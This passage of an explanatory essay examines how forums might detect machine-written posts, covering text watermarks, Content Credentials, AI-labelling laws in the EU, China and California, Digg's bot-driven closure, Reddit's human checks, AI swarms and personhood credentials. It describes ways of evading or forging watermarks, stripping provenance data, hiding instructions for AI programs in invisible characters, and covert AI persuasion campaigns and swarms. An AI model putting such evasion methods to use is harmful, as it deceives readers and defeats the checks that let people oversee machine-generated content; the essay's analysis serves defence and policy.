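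The theorem applies in practice only if its two assumptions hold outside the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues argue that they will get easier to meet as models improve, because a model that can write a good answer can usually also recognise one. The first assumption is weakest where quality is hard to judge, such as in specialised subjects. The second fails if a request has only one good answer, but then the model has no choice of words and can't watermark the text anyway.

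The walk preserves quality but not meaning, so the final text may argue something different. It is useless to someone who needs a particular text, but it would suit an astroturfing campaign that needs a hundred good letters against a rule, whatever reasons they give. Such a campaign has easier options, such as using a model that adds no watermark. Watermarks are still useful on forums despite the theorem, because many people paste a chatbot's answer without trying to hide it, and even a weak watermark is enough to detect this if the text is long.

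### Forged marks

Someone might also forge a watermark on text that the model didn't write. *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (2024) cites research showing that people can learn to imitate many watermarks by studying enough marked text. Tamim and Khan cite a 2025 study by Yi and colleagues that imitated several watermarks this way, including SynthID-Text. Tamim and Khan also note that a model trained on another model's output may inherit traces of its watermark. So even a correct detection leaves some doubt about which model wrote the text.

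If a watermark survives edits, someone can change a few words of a marked answer to add an insult, and the test will still attribute the text to the original model. The test could also flag a person who quotes a long chatbot answer in order to criticise it.

Watermark forgery seems less dangerous on a forum than elsewhere because posts are attached to accounts, so a forger could frame a member only by getting that member to publish the forger's words. Letters to regulators are easier targets because campaigns often give supporters standard wording. An opponent could circulate a watermarked template among genuine supporters, then cite the watermark as evidence that the campaign was fake.

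### Text that carries no mark

The open-source version of SynthID-Text is part of the software that generates the text and, according to Google's documentation, needs no extra training of the model. The green list works the same way. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, can therefore run it without a watermark. Some companies also don't watermark the text from their commercial models. The Zurich researchers used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on r/ChangeMyView, so a test for Google's watermark would have detected their posts only by chance.

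Suppose 500 of a forum's 10,000 posts are machine-written, and a quarter of those come from a watermarked model. A test that catches 85% of watermarked posts and wrongly flags 1% of other posts would flag about 110 of the 500 and miss nearly four in five. If moderators treated unflagged posts as human-written, people using models without watermarks would benefit.

Watermarks may be more useful for measuring how much text is machine-written than for judging single posts. In Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said regulators had no way to know what share of a platform's content was AI-generated. He thought that share would be much easier to determine if the five leading providers marked their output.

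The arithmetic supports him, even for short comments. Suppose there are a million comments of 20 tokens each, and 1% of them come from a marked model that picks green tokens 70% of the time. Then 50.2% of the 20 million tokens will be green, while chance would typically move the figure away from 50% by only about 0.01 percentage points. A key holder could therefore measure the marked share fairly precisely without being able to tell which comments were marked. Human writing might not average exactly 50%, because people repeat common phrases, so the key holder would first have to measure its average on comments from before 2022.

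### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI has also developed a text watermark but had not released it as of October 2024, according to Axios. In a blog post that August explaining its hesitation, OpenAI described the method as highly accurate and able to survive local changes such as light paraphrasing, but said that people could easily get around it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It was also concerned that a watermark could harm some groups more than others, for example by stigmatising AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers.

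The first reason applies to every text watermark, including Google's, but Google chose to use one anyway. Google DeepMind (2024) acknowledged that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying AI content. Images contain much more information than text in which to hide a mark, and OpenAI does mark its images. Rijo lists OpenAI among the four companies whose images, video or audio the SynthID website can recognise.

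The second reason, which is more serious for forums, is that a watermark shows that a model chose the words, but not who came up with the ideas. If someone writes a post in Spanish and has Gemini translate it into English, the translation may carry the same mark as a post that Gemini wrote from a one-line request. The translation's mark would probably be weaker, because the model has fewer choices when translating, but a yes-or-no test would not show the difference. Hacker News bans both kinds of post, so the difference would not affect its rule. A forum that allows AI-assisted posts would have to ask the author how they used the model.

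## Content Credentials and the laws on labelling AI content

Content Credentials are a technical standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin to the file itself. Anyone can check this record, whereas a watermark is hidden in the wording and usually only the company that added it can test for it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and Google, maintains the standard.

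### A photo from camera to post

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports Content Credentials, the camera adds a manifest, a small block of data recording which device took the picture and when. The manifest also includes a hash, a short number computed from the image. Changing a single pixel would give a completely different number, so the hash ties the manifest to that picture. The camera then signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes with a certificate from whoever vouches for the camera.

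The photographer then crops the picture in an editing program. The program writes a second manifest containing the camera's manifest, a record of the crop and the hash of the cropped picture, then signs it with its own key. A reader's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and checks whether the certificates come from issuers on a trusted list. If somebody later paints out a car with a program that ignores the format, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

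C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, defines a trust model for judging these records. The model helps a reader decide whether to trust the signer, but it can't establish that the flood happened. A camera pointed at a screen showing an AI-generated image of a flood would produce a valid manifest.

The record is most likely to disappear when the photographer posts the picture. Social media sites usually compress pictures, which changes the file so that it no longer matches the hash, and they may delete the attached data. Readers then learn about the record only if the site checked it when the picture was uploaded and displays the result.

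Two tests in October 2025 suggest that few sites did so. The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. Both tests are more than a year old, and because they covered pictures and video, they are only indirect evidence about written posts.

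Platforms' written rules are also patchy. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policy pages of 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that 27 had stated rules on AI content. Of these, 18 asked users to disclose it or labelled it themselves, and 25 applied existing rules to it, such as those against impersonation. Only five restricted AI content that broke no other rule, as Stack Overflow's ban does.

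Only nine platforms defined AI content, and their definitions conflict. TikTok's covers AI-generated or AI-modified images, video and audio, but not text. Pixiv, an art site, counts only work in which AI did all or most of the production. A text post written with AI help would probably not count on either site. Gao and colleagues also caution that platforms may not do what they promise on their pages, and Indicator's results suggest the caution is justified.

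### The same steps for a comment

A photo file has room for extra data, but a typed comment, like the one about the heat pump whose drain froze twice, is only a string of characters. C2PA's implementation guidance therefore gives text as an example of a format that can't hold a manifest, and suggests storing the manifest in an outside repository. Readers would then need a way to get from the comment to its manifest.

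Version 2.4 of the specification offers three ways to attach a record, called a manifest, to text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the documentation for a software library, describes them. A web page can hold the manifest, or a link to it, in its underlying code. A structured file, such as a computer program, can hold it in a comment block. For plain text, the library converts the manifest into invisible characters.

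These characters come from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in computer text. Unicode has 256 "variation selectors", which normally tell a program which version of a symbol to show. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each byte of the manifest becomes one selector. In January, Constable and Hadley (2026) raised the scheme with Unicode's technical committee for discussion in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, without recommending a response.

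According to the library's documentation, the invisible characters survive copying and pasting. So copying text no longer has to drop the record, but several ordinary things still can:

- **Length.** A manifest of 5,000 bytes, which is a plausible size once it includes certificates, would add 5,000 invisible characters to a comment with perhaps 150 visible ones. A forum with a length limit might reject it.
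- **Cleaning.** Sites have good reasons to remove invisible characters, since people can also use them to hide instructions meant for AI programs.
- **Editing.** Correcting a typo or quoting half the comment changes the text, so the hash no longer matches.
- **Deliberate removal.** Anyone who wants to hide where a text came from can delete the characters with one line of code.

No major discussion forum appears to sign comments in this way or check them for signatures. It is also unclear whose signature would help. A chatbot could sign its answers, which would inform readers as long as the people pasting them left the signed record in place. A forum could sign every comment, but this would confirm only that a certain account posted certain words at a certain time, which the page already shows. A writing program could sign whatever somebody types into it, but it can't detect whether the person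 is composing the text or copying a chatbot's answer from another screen.

### What a missing signature shows

A valid signature is evidence of where something came from. A missing one shows very little until nearly everyone signs. Suppose that 50 of a forum's 1,000 posts are machine-written and that none of those carries a signature marking it as human work. The table gives the chance that an unsigned post is machine-written:

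| Share of human posts with a signature | Unsigned human posts | Chance that an unsigned post is machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 34% |
| 99% | about 10 | 84% |

Even if 90% of people signed their posts, a reader who dismissed every unsigned post as machine-written would be wrong roughly two times in three.

If 99% of people signed their posts, a reader who assumed an unsigned post came from a bot would usually be right, but the few honest people without signatures would have trouble being believed. Some would have an old phone or unusual software, and others would be hiding their identity for good reason, such as an employee describing abuse by a manager. A signature doesn't have to include a name, but it relies on a certificate issued to a device, program or account. If the certificate is specific to one phone or person, anyone with access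 to the issuer's records could link the signer's posts to each other or to a name. The employee would then have to risk being identified or risk being taken for a bot.

Marking machine-written text puts much less pressure on anonymous writers, because people who write their own posts don't have to sign them. The marks needn't identify anyone. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports Anthropic's assurance that the watermark it plans for future Claude models can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. However, a missing mark is also weak evidence that a person wrote a post, because many machine-written posts come from models that add none.

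### The European Union's rules

The EU requires most companies that offer generative AI to mark its output. The duties are in Article 50 of its AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, an amending law called the AI Omnibus had postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the Omnibus did not postpone the transparency duties in the same way. However, the Omnibus gave companies whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Jarovsky (2026) noted the end of that grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

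The Act gives separate duties to providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and deployers, which use those systems for professional purposes. Who has to do something about a machine-written comment therefore depends on how it reached the forum. The table follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding:

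| How the comment got there | What Article 50 requires | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| A member pasted a chatbot's answer in their spare time | A machine-readable mark, with exceptions | The chatbot's provider |
| A company published generated text to inform people about a public issue | A visible label, unless a person reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility | The company, as deployer |
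| A bot replied to members by itself | The bot must disclose that it is an AI | The bot's provider |

A forum that only hosts the comment is not liable in any of these cases. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content, but the Act doesn't require them to.

Under the final guidelines, the exemption for personal use covers even deepfakes that people make in a personal capacity and share on social media. Conventus Law reports that the draft would not have exempted someone who shared a deepfake of a local mayor to criticise the mayor's policies. But a person who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. This could matter a lot on LinkedIn, where many people post to promote their work and machine-written posts are common.

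A professional needs to label AI-generated text only if it aims to inform the public about a matter of public interest. Such matters include politics, public health, the environment and consumer safety, and opinions can count as informing the public. A consultant's generated post on air-quality rules would probably need a label, while a generated fantasy novel would not.

The consultant could avoid the label by using the exception for human review. The reviewer must know the subject and check the facts; correcting the spelling is not enough. A person or company must also accept legal responsibility for the text and should publish their contact details. A forum reader might reasonably prefer this to a label, because somebody is then responsible for the claims. Judging by the experiments with labelled messages, a label may do little to make an argument less persuasive.

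The Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView might not have needed labels even under these rules. The Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, along with their output. The European Commission gives as one example a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A court might not extend the exemption to an unannounced trial on a public forum, and research ethics rules would still apply.

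### What the marking duty leaves out

Companies don't have to mark text when their AI tools only correct its grammar, lightly polish its style or translate it, according to the guidelines. This should help people who write in a second language. Rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning requires a mark. A chatbot can do all of these things in one conversation, so its provider may find it simpler to mark everything. The guidelines also exclude computer code, which makes up much of a typical Stack Overflow answer.

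The labelling rules leave a gap for short comments. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can show that they comply with the law. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Signatories must add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark to files, but only the watermark to ordinary text, because "free-form text cannot transport metadata". The watermark is compulsory only above 200 tokens, or about 150 words, and most forum comments are shorter than that.

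By the end of July 2026 the code had 190 signatories, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the companies whose models the Zurich researchers used. Most of the researchers' comments were longer than 150 words, so a similar campaign using these companies' own chatbots today would probably leave watermarks in many of its comments. Operators could avoid the watermarks by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Under the guidelines, open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50, but providers of models that aren't complete systems are exempt, and a covert operator is unlikely to add the missing watermark.

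Moderators may also be unable to test for the watermarks. Signatories must provide free detection tools, but the code by Bontcheva and colleagues lets them limit text tests to verified experts for now, because the results can mislead. Its examples of such experts are journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators. It doesn't mention volunteer moderators, who would have to persuade each company that they qualify. None of the deployers that the European Commission names as examples of signatories, such as Lufthansa and Getty Images, is a discussion forum.

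A company that breaks Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is whichever is lower. National authorities do most of the enforcing, which has barely begun. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Poland's AI office, which started work on 28 October, as the first such body set up in the EU. The report adds that common technical standards for marking and detection are still unfinished.

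### China's rules

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content, in force since 1 September 2025, cover ordinary machine-written comments. Gao and colleagues wrote that these were then the only nationwide rules requiring labels on every kind of AI content in any public online space.

Under the Measures, the company that runs the chatbot must add a visible notice to the text and a hidden one to the metadata of any file the chatbot produces. A member who posts machine-written text must declare it and use the site's labelling tool. The site must check posts for the hidden notice. It must label a post as AI-generated if it finds the notice, as possibly AI-generated if it finds no notice but the member has declared the text, and as suspected AI-generated if it finds only other traces of AI.

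A pasted comment has no file metadata, so the site has to rely on the member's honesty or on its own detection. Since detectors are least reliable on short texts, the site could wrongly put a "suspected" label on a member who writes short, formal comments. That would probably do more damage than an accusation from another member.

The Measures leave penalties to other laws. A company, site or member could be liable for failing in its own duty. Chinese law also requires sites to verify users' real identities, so the authorities can trace a member who didn't declare a post. This makes the duty to declare easier to enforce than it would be on Reddit, but members lack the anonymity that Reddit's users have.

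### California's rules

The California AI Transparency Act covers AI-generated pictures, video and audio, but not text such as machine-written comments. It applies to companies whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the content their systems generate, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation for each day it continues. A 2025 amendment moved the Act's start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

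The same amendment covers posting to a platform, when the photographer's record is most likely to disappear. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must let users see the provenance data that files carry, and must not knowingly strip out data that meets recognised standards. Makers of new cameras and phones will have their own duties in 2028. If platforms comply, the photo of the flooded street should keep its provenance data when the photographer posts it, but the comments underneath will have none.

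An older California law, in force since 2019, does cover some comments. It forbids using a bot to deceive Californians about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. The person using the bot is liable unless they disclose that it is a bot. But an account is a bot under the law only if software produces all or nearly all of its posts without a person, so the law probably doesn't cover a campaign worker who pastes in each generated comment by hand.

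## Digg's closure and Reddit's check for a human

Labels, watermarks and signatures apply to the content of a post. A vote has no wording to mark or test, yet on many forums votes decide which posts people see. In March 2026 Digg, a site where members shared, discussed and voted on links, closed two months after its relaunch. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said the company could no longer trust its votes or comments.

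### Two months of the new Digg

Kevin Rose founded Digg in 2004, and it was very popular before many of its members left, some over a redesign. Rose bought it back in 2025 with Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. According to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*, the company expected bots and planned to combine several signs that an account belonged to a genuine participant. It also considered requiring people to prove they owned a product before joining some communities, which would have helped a reader of the heat pump post more than a detector could.

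The open beta began on 14 January 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Spammers quickly noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so a link there could raise their pages in search results even if no member clicked on it. In the closing letter, Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), Mezzell wrote that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and standard outside ones, but that "none of it was enough". Without real votes and comments, he wrote, "you've lost the foundation a community platform is built on".

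### What a false vote does

Suppose two equally good posts go up in the same hour, and 2% of the people who see each post vote for it. Somebody buys 20 votes for the first post, which lift it to the top of the page, where 5,000 people see it. The second stays further down, where 500 people see it. The first post earns 100 real votes and the second earns 10. If the forum later finds the 20 false votes and removes them, the score is still 100 to 10.

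Both posts in this example could be honest and written by people, and a reader could still be misled about what other members think. The losing post's author gets a tenth of the attention for the same work, and in the lemons model attention keeps careful writers posting.

Fake votes are also cheap. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) gives a seller's price of two cents for a Reddit upvote, but that price doesn't show how many bought votes get past Reddit's filters.

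People bought votes long before language models existed. A model can cheaply make the voting accounts look real, with a profile and a history of plausible comments, and it can also choose what to promote. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network of accounts that reads real people's posts and reposts whichever ones suit its owner's politics. The network publishes no generated text, so there is nothing for a detector or watermark test to find.

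### Did bots close Digg?

Mezzell's letter gives network effects as a second cause. People were loyal to the communities they already had elsewhere, and Digg underestimated how hard it would be to move them. He also conceded that offering Digg as an alternative to the established sites "wasn't imaginative enough". Perez's explanation in *Digg relaunches as an AI news aggregator after previous reboot failed* is likewise that Digg could neither manage its bots nor set itself apart from Reddit.

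A chief executive who is laying off staff has a reason to stress a cause outside the company. The letter doesn't say how many votes were false or how many real people used the site, so outsiders can't separate the two causes. *digg is gone again* (2026), by a returning member, describes an active community building up again. Readers of Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026) were more critical. One had paid $5 for early access and learned of the closure only on Slashdot, and another complained of having to enter an emailed code at every login.

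Reddit has many bots and keeps growing, so bots alone don't close a forum. I think they did so much damage to Digg because it was small. Five thousand false votes a day would make little difference on Reddit, but they could decide the whole front page of a site with two thousand real voters. Digg's small size and its bots probably made each other worse, since a new site with few members is easy to manipulate, and a manipulated front page gives newcomers little reason to stay.

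Some Slashdot readers thought a fee would have helped. One pointed to Something Awful, an old forum that charges $10 to join and, in this reader's experience, has mostly kept spam out. If Digg had charged $5 per account, the owners of 20,000 banned accounts would have had to pay $100,000. But Adler and colleagues point out that fees fall hardest on people with low incomes and don't deter the most profitable abuse. A fee would also have worsened Digg's other problem, attracting members from Reddit.

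Digg came back in May 2026 as a site that collects news about artificial intelligence. It follows 1,000 people in AI research, investment and media, chosen from their connections on X, with OpenAI's Sam Altman at the top of the list, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Rose, now the chief executive, didn't say how the site keeps bots out. Relying on a list of known people makes bought votes from strangers less useful, but it also gives ordinary members much less say over what is worth reading.

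### Reddit's labels and checks

Reddit stayed open to strangers but decided to check whether a few accounts were run by humans. On 25 March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that accounts using permitted automation would carry an [App] label. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) describes two versions, one for programs built on Reddit's own developer platform and one for other automated accounts that their owners have registered or Reddit has identified. The label appeared on account profiles from 31 March.

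Most of the known bots on Reddit are useful. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) studied 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots and rated by replying "good bot" or "bad bot". They sorted the accounts into 18 types, including moderators, game and programming specialists, and bots that reply when called. The number of active bots began to fall at the start of 2022, before Reddit started charging for automated access in 2023. The researchers mostly left out Reddit's own AutoModerator because it is so active, with more than 600 million comments since 2015.

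That decline is not evidence that covert bots are disappearing. An account entered the collection only if users had recognised it as a bot and cast at least ten votes on it, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this undercounts covert bots. The Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView, which nobody publicly accused of being bots, would not have qualified. The [App] label also undercounts covert bots, because it mostly covers those whose owners have no reason to hide them.

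Reddit deals with undeclared bots by removing accounts and checking for a human. It says it removes an average of 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees them. These removals are a long-standing practice, according to PPC Land (2026). The figure doesn't show how many bots remain, and it could rise either because Reddit is catching a larger share or because more bots are arriving.

The check applies only to accounts that seem automated, which Huffman described as rare. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit would begin with passkeys and Face ID, Apple's face recognition. A passkey is a secret key that a phone, computer or security key stores and uses after its owner does something physical, such as touching it or looking at the camera. Reddit learns that somebody probably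 did this, but not who.

Reddit also doesn't learn whether the same person has passed the check for another account, so someone running 30 accounts can pass it 30 times. The Zurich team could have done this easily, since a researcher already read each comment before it went out. The check works better against a program that runs thousands of accounts unsupervised, because a person would have to attend to each account that Reddit challenged.

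Huffman is also considering World ID, a service that tries to establish that each user is a different person. He called services that check government documents the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option and would use them only where the law requires it, as in Britain and Australia. He said that under any method, Reddit would not learn a member's real identity and the outside service would not learn their username.

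Reddit lets real people post machine-written text unless a community's rules forbid it. Huffman called writing with AI "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". A member who passes the check can therefore publish a chatbot's answer under every post on the site, unless moderators stop it.

### Who gets asked for proof

Reddit also plans to count members' complaints as evidence, including comments that call an account a bot. PPC Land reports that this worried members. Instagram had wrongly classed one member's account as automated, and she could not get it back even with videos of herself. Members could also use reports to burden people whose opinions they dislike, and Huffman's announcement described no specific safeguard against that.

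The worry is reasonable, since accusations matched the writing itself so poorly in the study by Miklian and Katsos. An accusation in a thread is an insult the writer can ignore, but if enough accusations trigger a check, the writer has to prove they are human to keep the account. A passkey makes this quick for someone with a recent phone, so the harm depends a good deal on which method Reddit uses.

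Since 2025 Reddit has also let members hide their posting history, which makes it harder for other members to judge accounts themselves. Moderators complained that bot farms were using this to conceal coordinated posting. One suggested requiring accounts to be a year old before they could hide anything, to raise the cost of running a bot farm.

In July, Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) described Reddit's efforts to stop brands from planting disguised advertisements in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. OpenAI and Google's parent company both pay for access to Reddit's discussions, so a planted recommendation can reach people who have never visited the site. In October, Reddit said it would require people to log in even to read, partly to curb automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Bots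 can have accounts too, so a login doesn't prove that a visitor is human.

Reddit has financial reasons both to keep bots out and to tolerate them. Advertisers and AI companies pay for what they take to be human conversation, so visible bots would hurt its revenue. But fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that a site uses to sell advertising, and unnoticed bots don't put customers off.

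### Swarms

Reddit's check depends on automated accounts looking automated, and they may not continue to. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep the same identities and memories over time, pursue a shared aim in different voices, and adjust to how people respond. These swarms need little human supervision and can work across several sites. Older botnets could be detected because they posted the same words at the same times. Agents that use local slang and post at irregular times would leave fewer such traces.

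A swarm's accounts could make an opinion look widely held by expressing it in several communities that normally disagree and by liking each other's posts. Readers would count one operator's view many times, as they would if one person wrote all eleven replies. The false majority can also persuade real people, who then vote and post sincerely.

Schroeder and colleagues present most of this as a projection, and their own historical example is a reason to treat it cautiously. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. People ran that campaign by hand, so cost limited what they could try. A swarm would be cheaper and could test thousands of variations, but it would still have to reach people who don't already agree with its message.

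The paper recommends looking for unusual coordination rather than judging whether individual claims are true. In the Telegram study by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, this approach worked much better against busy campaigns than against quiet ones. A forum could instead try to limit how many accounts one operator can have.

### One credential per person

A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to a real and distinct person, without saying who. Adler and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, set two requirements for it. The issuer gives each person at most one credential, and nobody can use it to trace what that person does online. In their outline, it could work like this:

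1. **Enrolment.** Ana applies to an issuer, which might be a government, a charity or a company. It checks that she is a person and has not enrolled before, using an identity document, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or people who vouch for her.
2. **Keys.** Ana's phone holds a private key that never leaves it. The issuer adds the matching public key to its list of valid ones. It can record that her passport has been used without recording which key is hers.
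3. **Proof.** When Ana joins a forum, her phone proves that it holds a private key matching some public key on the list. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The forum learns that the proof is valid, but not which key it matches.
4. **A number for each site.** Her phone also combines her credential with the forum's identity to compute a number, called a nullifier. Suppose it is 4817 on this forum. It will be 4817 every time she uses the same credential there, but a different number on any other site, and nobody can work backwards from it to her key.
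5. **The limit.** The forum stores 4817. If Ana tries to open a second account, the same number comes up and the forum can refuse. If it bans her, it can refuse 4817 in future.

The nullifier is a number that shows a site when two of its accounts belong to the same person, which Reddit's passkey check doesn't do. Without it, Ana could use one valid credential to open a thousand accounts. The number also has to differ between sites, or a hospital forum and a political one could compare their lists and find the members they share.

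Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that nobody depends on a single one. If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers, and each issuer gives one per person, one person could open three accounts. An operator who wanted 5,000 accounts would need the credentials of at least 1,667 people.

A limit of one account per person can help even when it doesn't reduce the number of machine-written posts. Suppose the Zurich team had four members with one account each. To post the 1,532 comments in the archive, each account would have needed about 383, or roughly three a day for four months, which is normal for a keen member. But each account would then have had to claim about eight times as many identities. A reader who opened its history might have found the same person claiming to be a surrogate mother, a male survivor of rape and a shelter worker. Detectors would also have more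 text from each account. Readers would benefit only if the forum let them see an account's history.

World ID is the largest existing system of this general type. Its Orb devices scan people's irises to check that they have not enrolled before. By July 2024 it had announced six million sign-ups, and some governments had restricted it over its handling of data. They later lifted some of those restrictions. Sam Altman co-founded Tools for Humanity, the company behind World ID, and also runs OpenAI, whose models write many of the posts that make such checks seem necessary. Adler and colleagues thank a Tools for Humanity employee for help, but say they endorse no particular system and didn't assess whether existing ones meet their requirements.

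### Pasted text and rented accounts

Anyone with a credential can paste a chatbot's answer into a forum, or hand the whole account to a program. Like the signature on a photograph, the credential doesn't show whether the content is true. Adler and colleagues reply that they aim to limit scale, since someone with a single account can't also supply the crowd that agrees with it. That addresses false majorities, but not the machine text most common on LinkedIn, where people post under their own names. Credentials also give honest writers limited help. When a Hacker News member accused westurner of posting an AI-written comment, a credential could have answered the charge of being a bot, but it wouldn't have settled who chose the words.

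People can also lend, sell or lose their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass checks on behalf of bots, to appear wherever one credential can verify many accounts. They propose a strict limit on the number of accounts each credential can verify per site, regular renewal, and credentials that soon expire. They add that a person with only one credential has more to lose by selling it.

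I'm less sure about the last point, because the loss depends on whether the owner uses the forum. Someone who has never visited Reddit loses nothing by renting out their place there. The privacy protection makes renting it out safer for them, since a ban on Reddit can't affect them on any other site. Regular renewal would still be a nuisance, and they would charge more because of it.

How quickly the forum catches rented accounts matters more than the rental price. If an account rents for $5 and casts 100 votes before a moderator notices, each vote costs five cents, not much more than the two cents Novaknown found. If the forum bans it after five votes, each costs a dollar. Today a banned operator can open a new account almost for free, but with credentials they would have to find another person to rent from. Credentials therefore make the forum's existing moderation more effective, but they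 can't replace it.

Recovering a lost credential involves a harder trade-off. If the issuer keeps no record of which key belongs to Ana, it can't cancel the old key when she loses her phone. Giving her a new one would leave two in circulation, and people could pretend to lose their keys to sell them. If the issuer does keep a record, somebody could steal or demand that record. Short expiry dates are a compromise. Ana only has to wait until her old key expires, but everyone has to renew more often.

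### People without credentials and the power of issuers

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identity document. Refugees may struggle to get or keep one. Iris or fingerprint scans could include many people without documents, but the scans require special equipment and may work less well for some groups. Adler and colleagues suggest accepting several kinds of credential and making them optional, so people without one can still use the basic service.

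An optional credential can become necessary in practice. If most members of a forum have one, readers will start to doubt those who don't. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that readers might discount unverified people or even treat what they write as disinformation. A forum could soften this by letting unverified accounts post freely but limiting their effect on its rankings, for example by giving them no vote until they had been members for a year. That would protect the front page from bought votes, though it would still give people with documents more influence than people without.

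Schroeder and colleagues call proof that a user is human "no panacea" for similar reasons, and worry especially about dissidents and whistleblowers. They prefer systems that let people verify themselves and still post anonymously. Cryptography can keep an issuer from seeing what Ana writes, but she may still not believe it. Several Reddit users said they would leave if the site made identity checks compulsory, whatever the technical safeguards. Someone who fears their government may stay silent if that government issues the credential, even if the cryptography is sound.

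A government that issues credentials could also refuse them to its critics, and a dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. Sites would have trouble noticing the false ones because they can't see who is behind a credential. Outside audits and public software code would reduce the risk of abuse, and with several issuers, people could leave one they distrusted. But each extra issuer that a forum accepts also allows everyone another account. If a forum accepted ten, the operator who wanted 5,000 accounts would need only 500 people.
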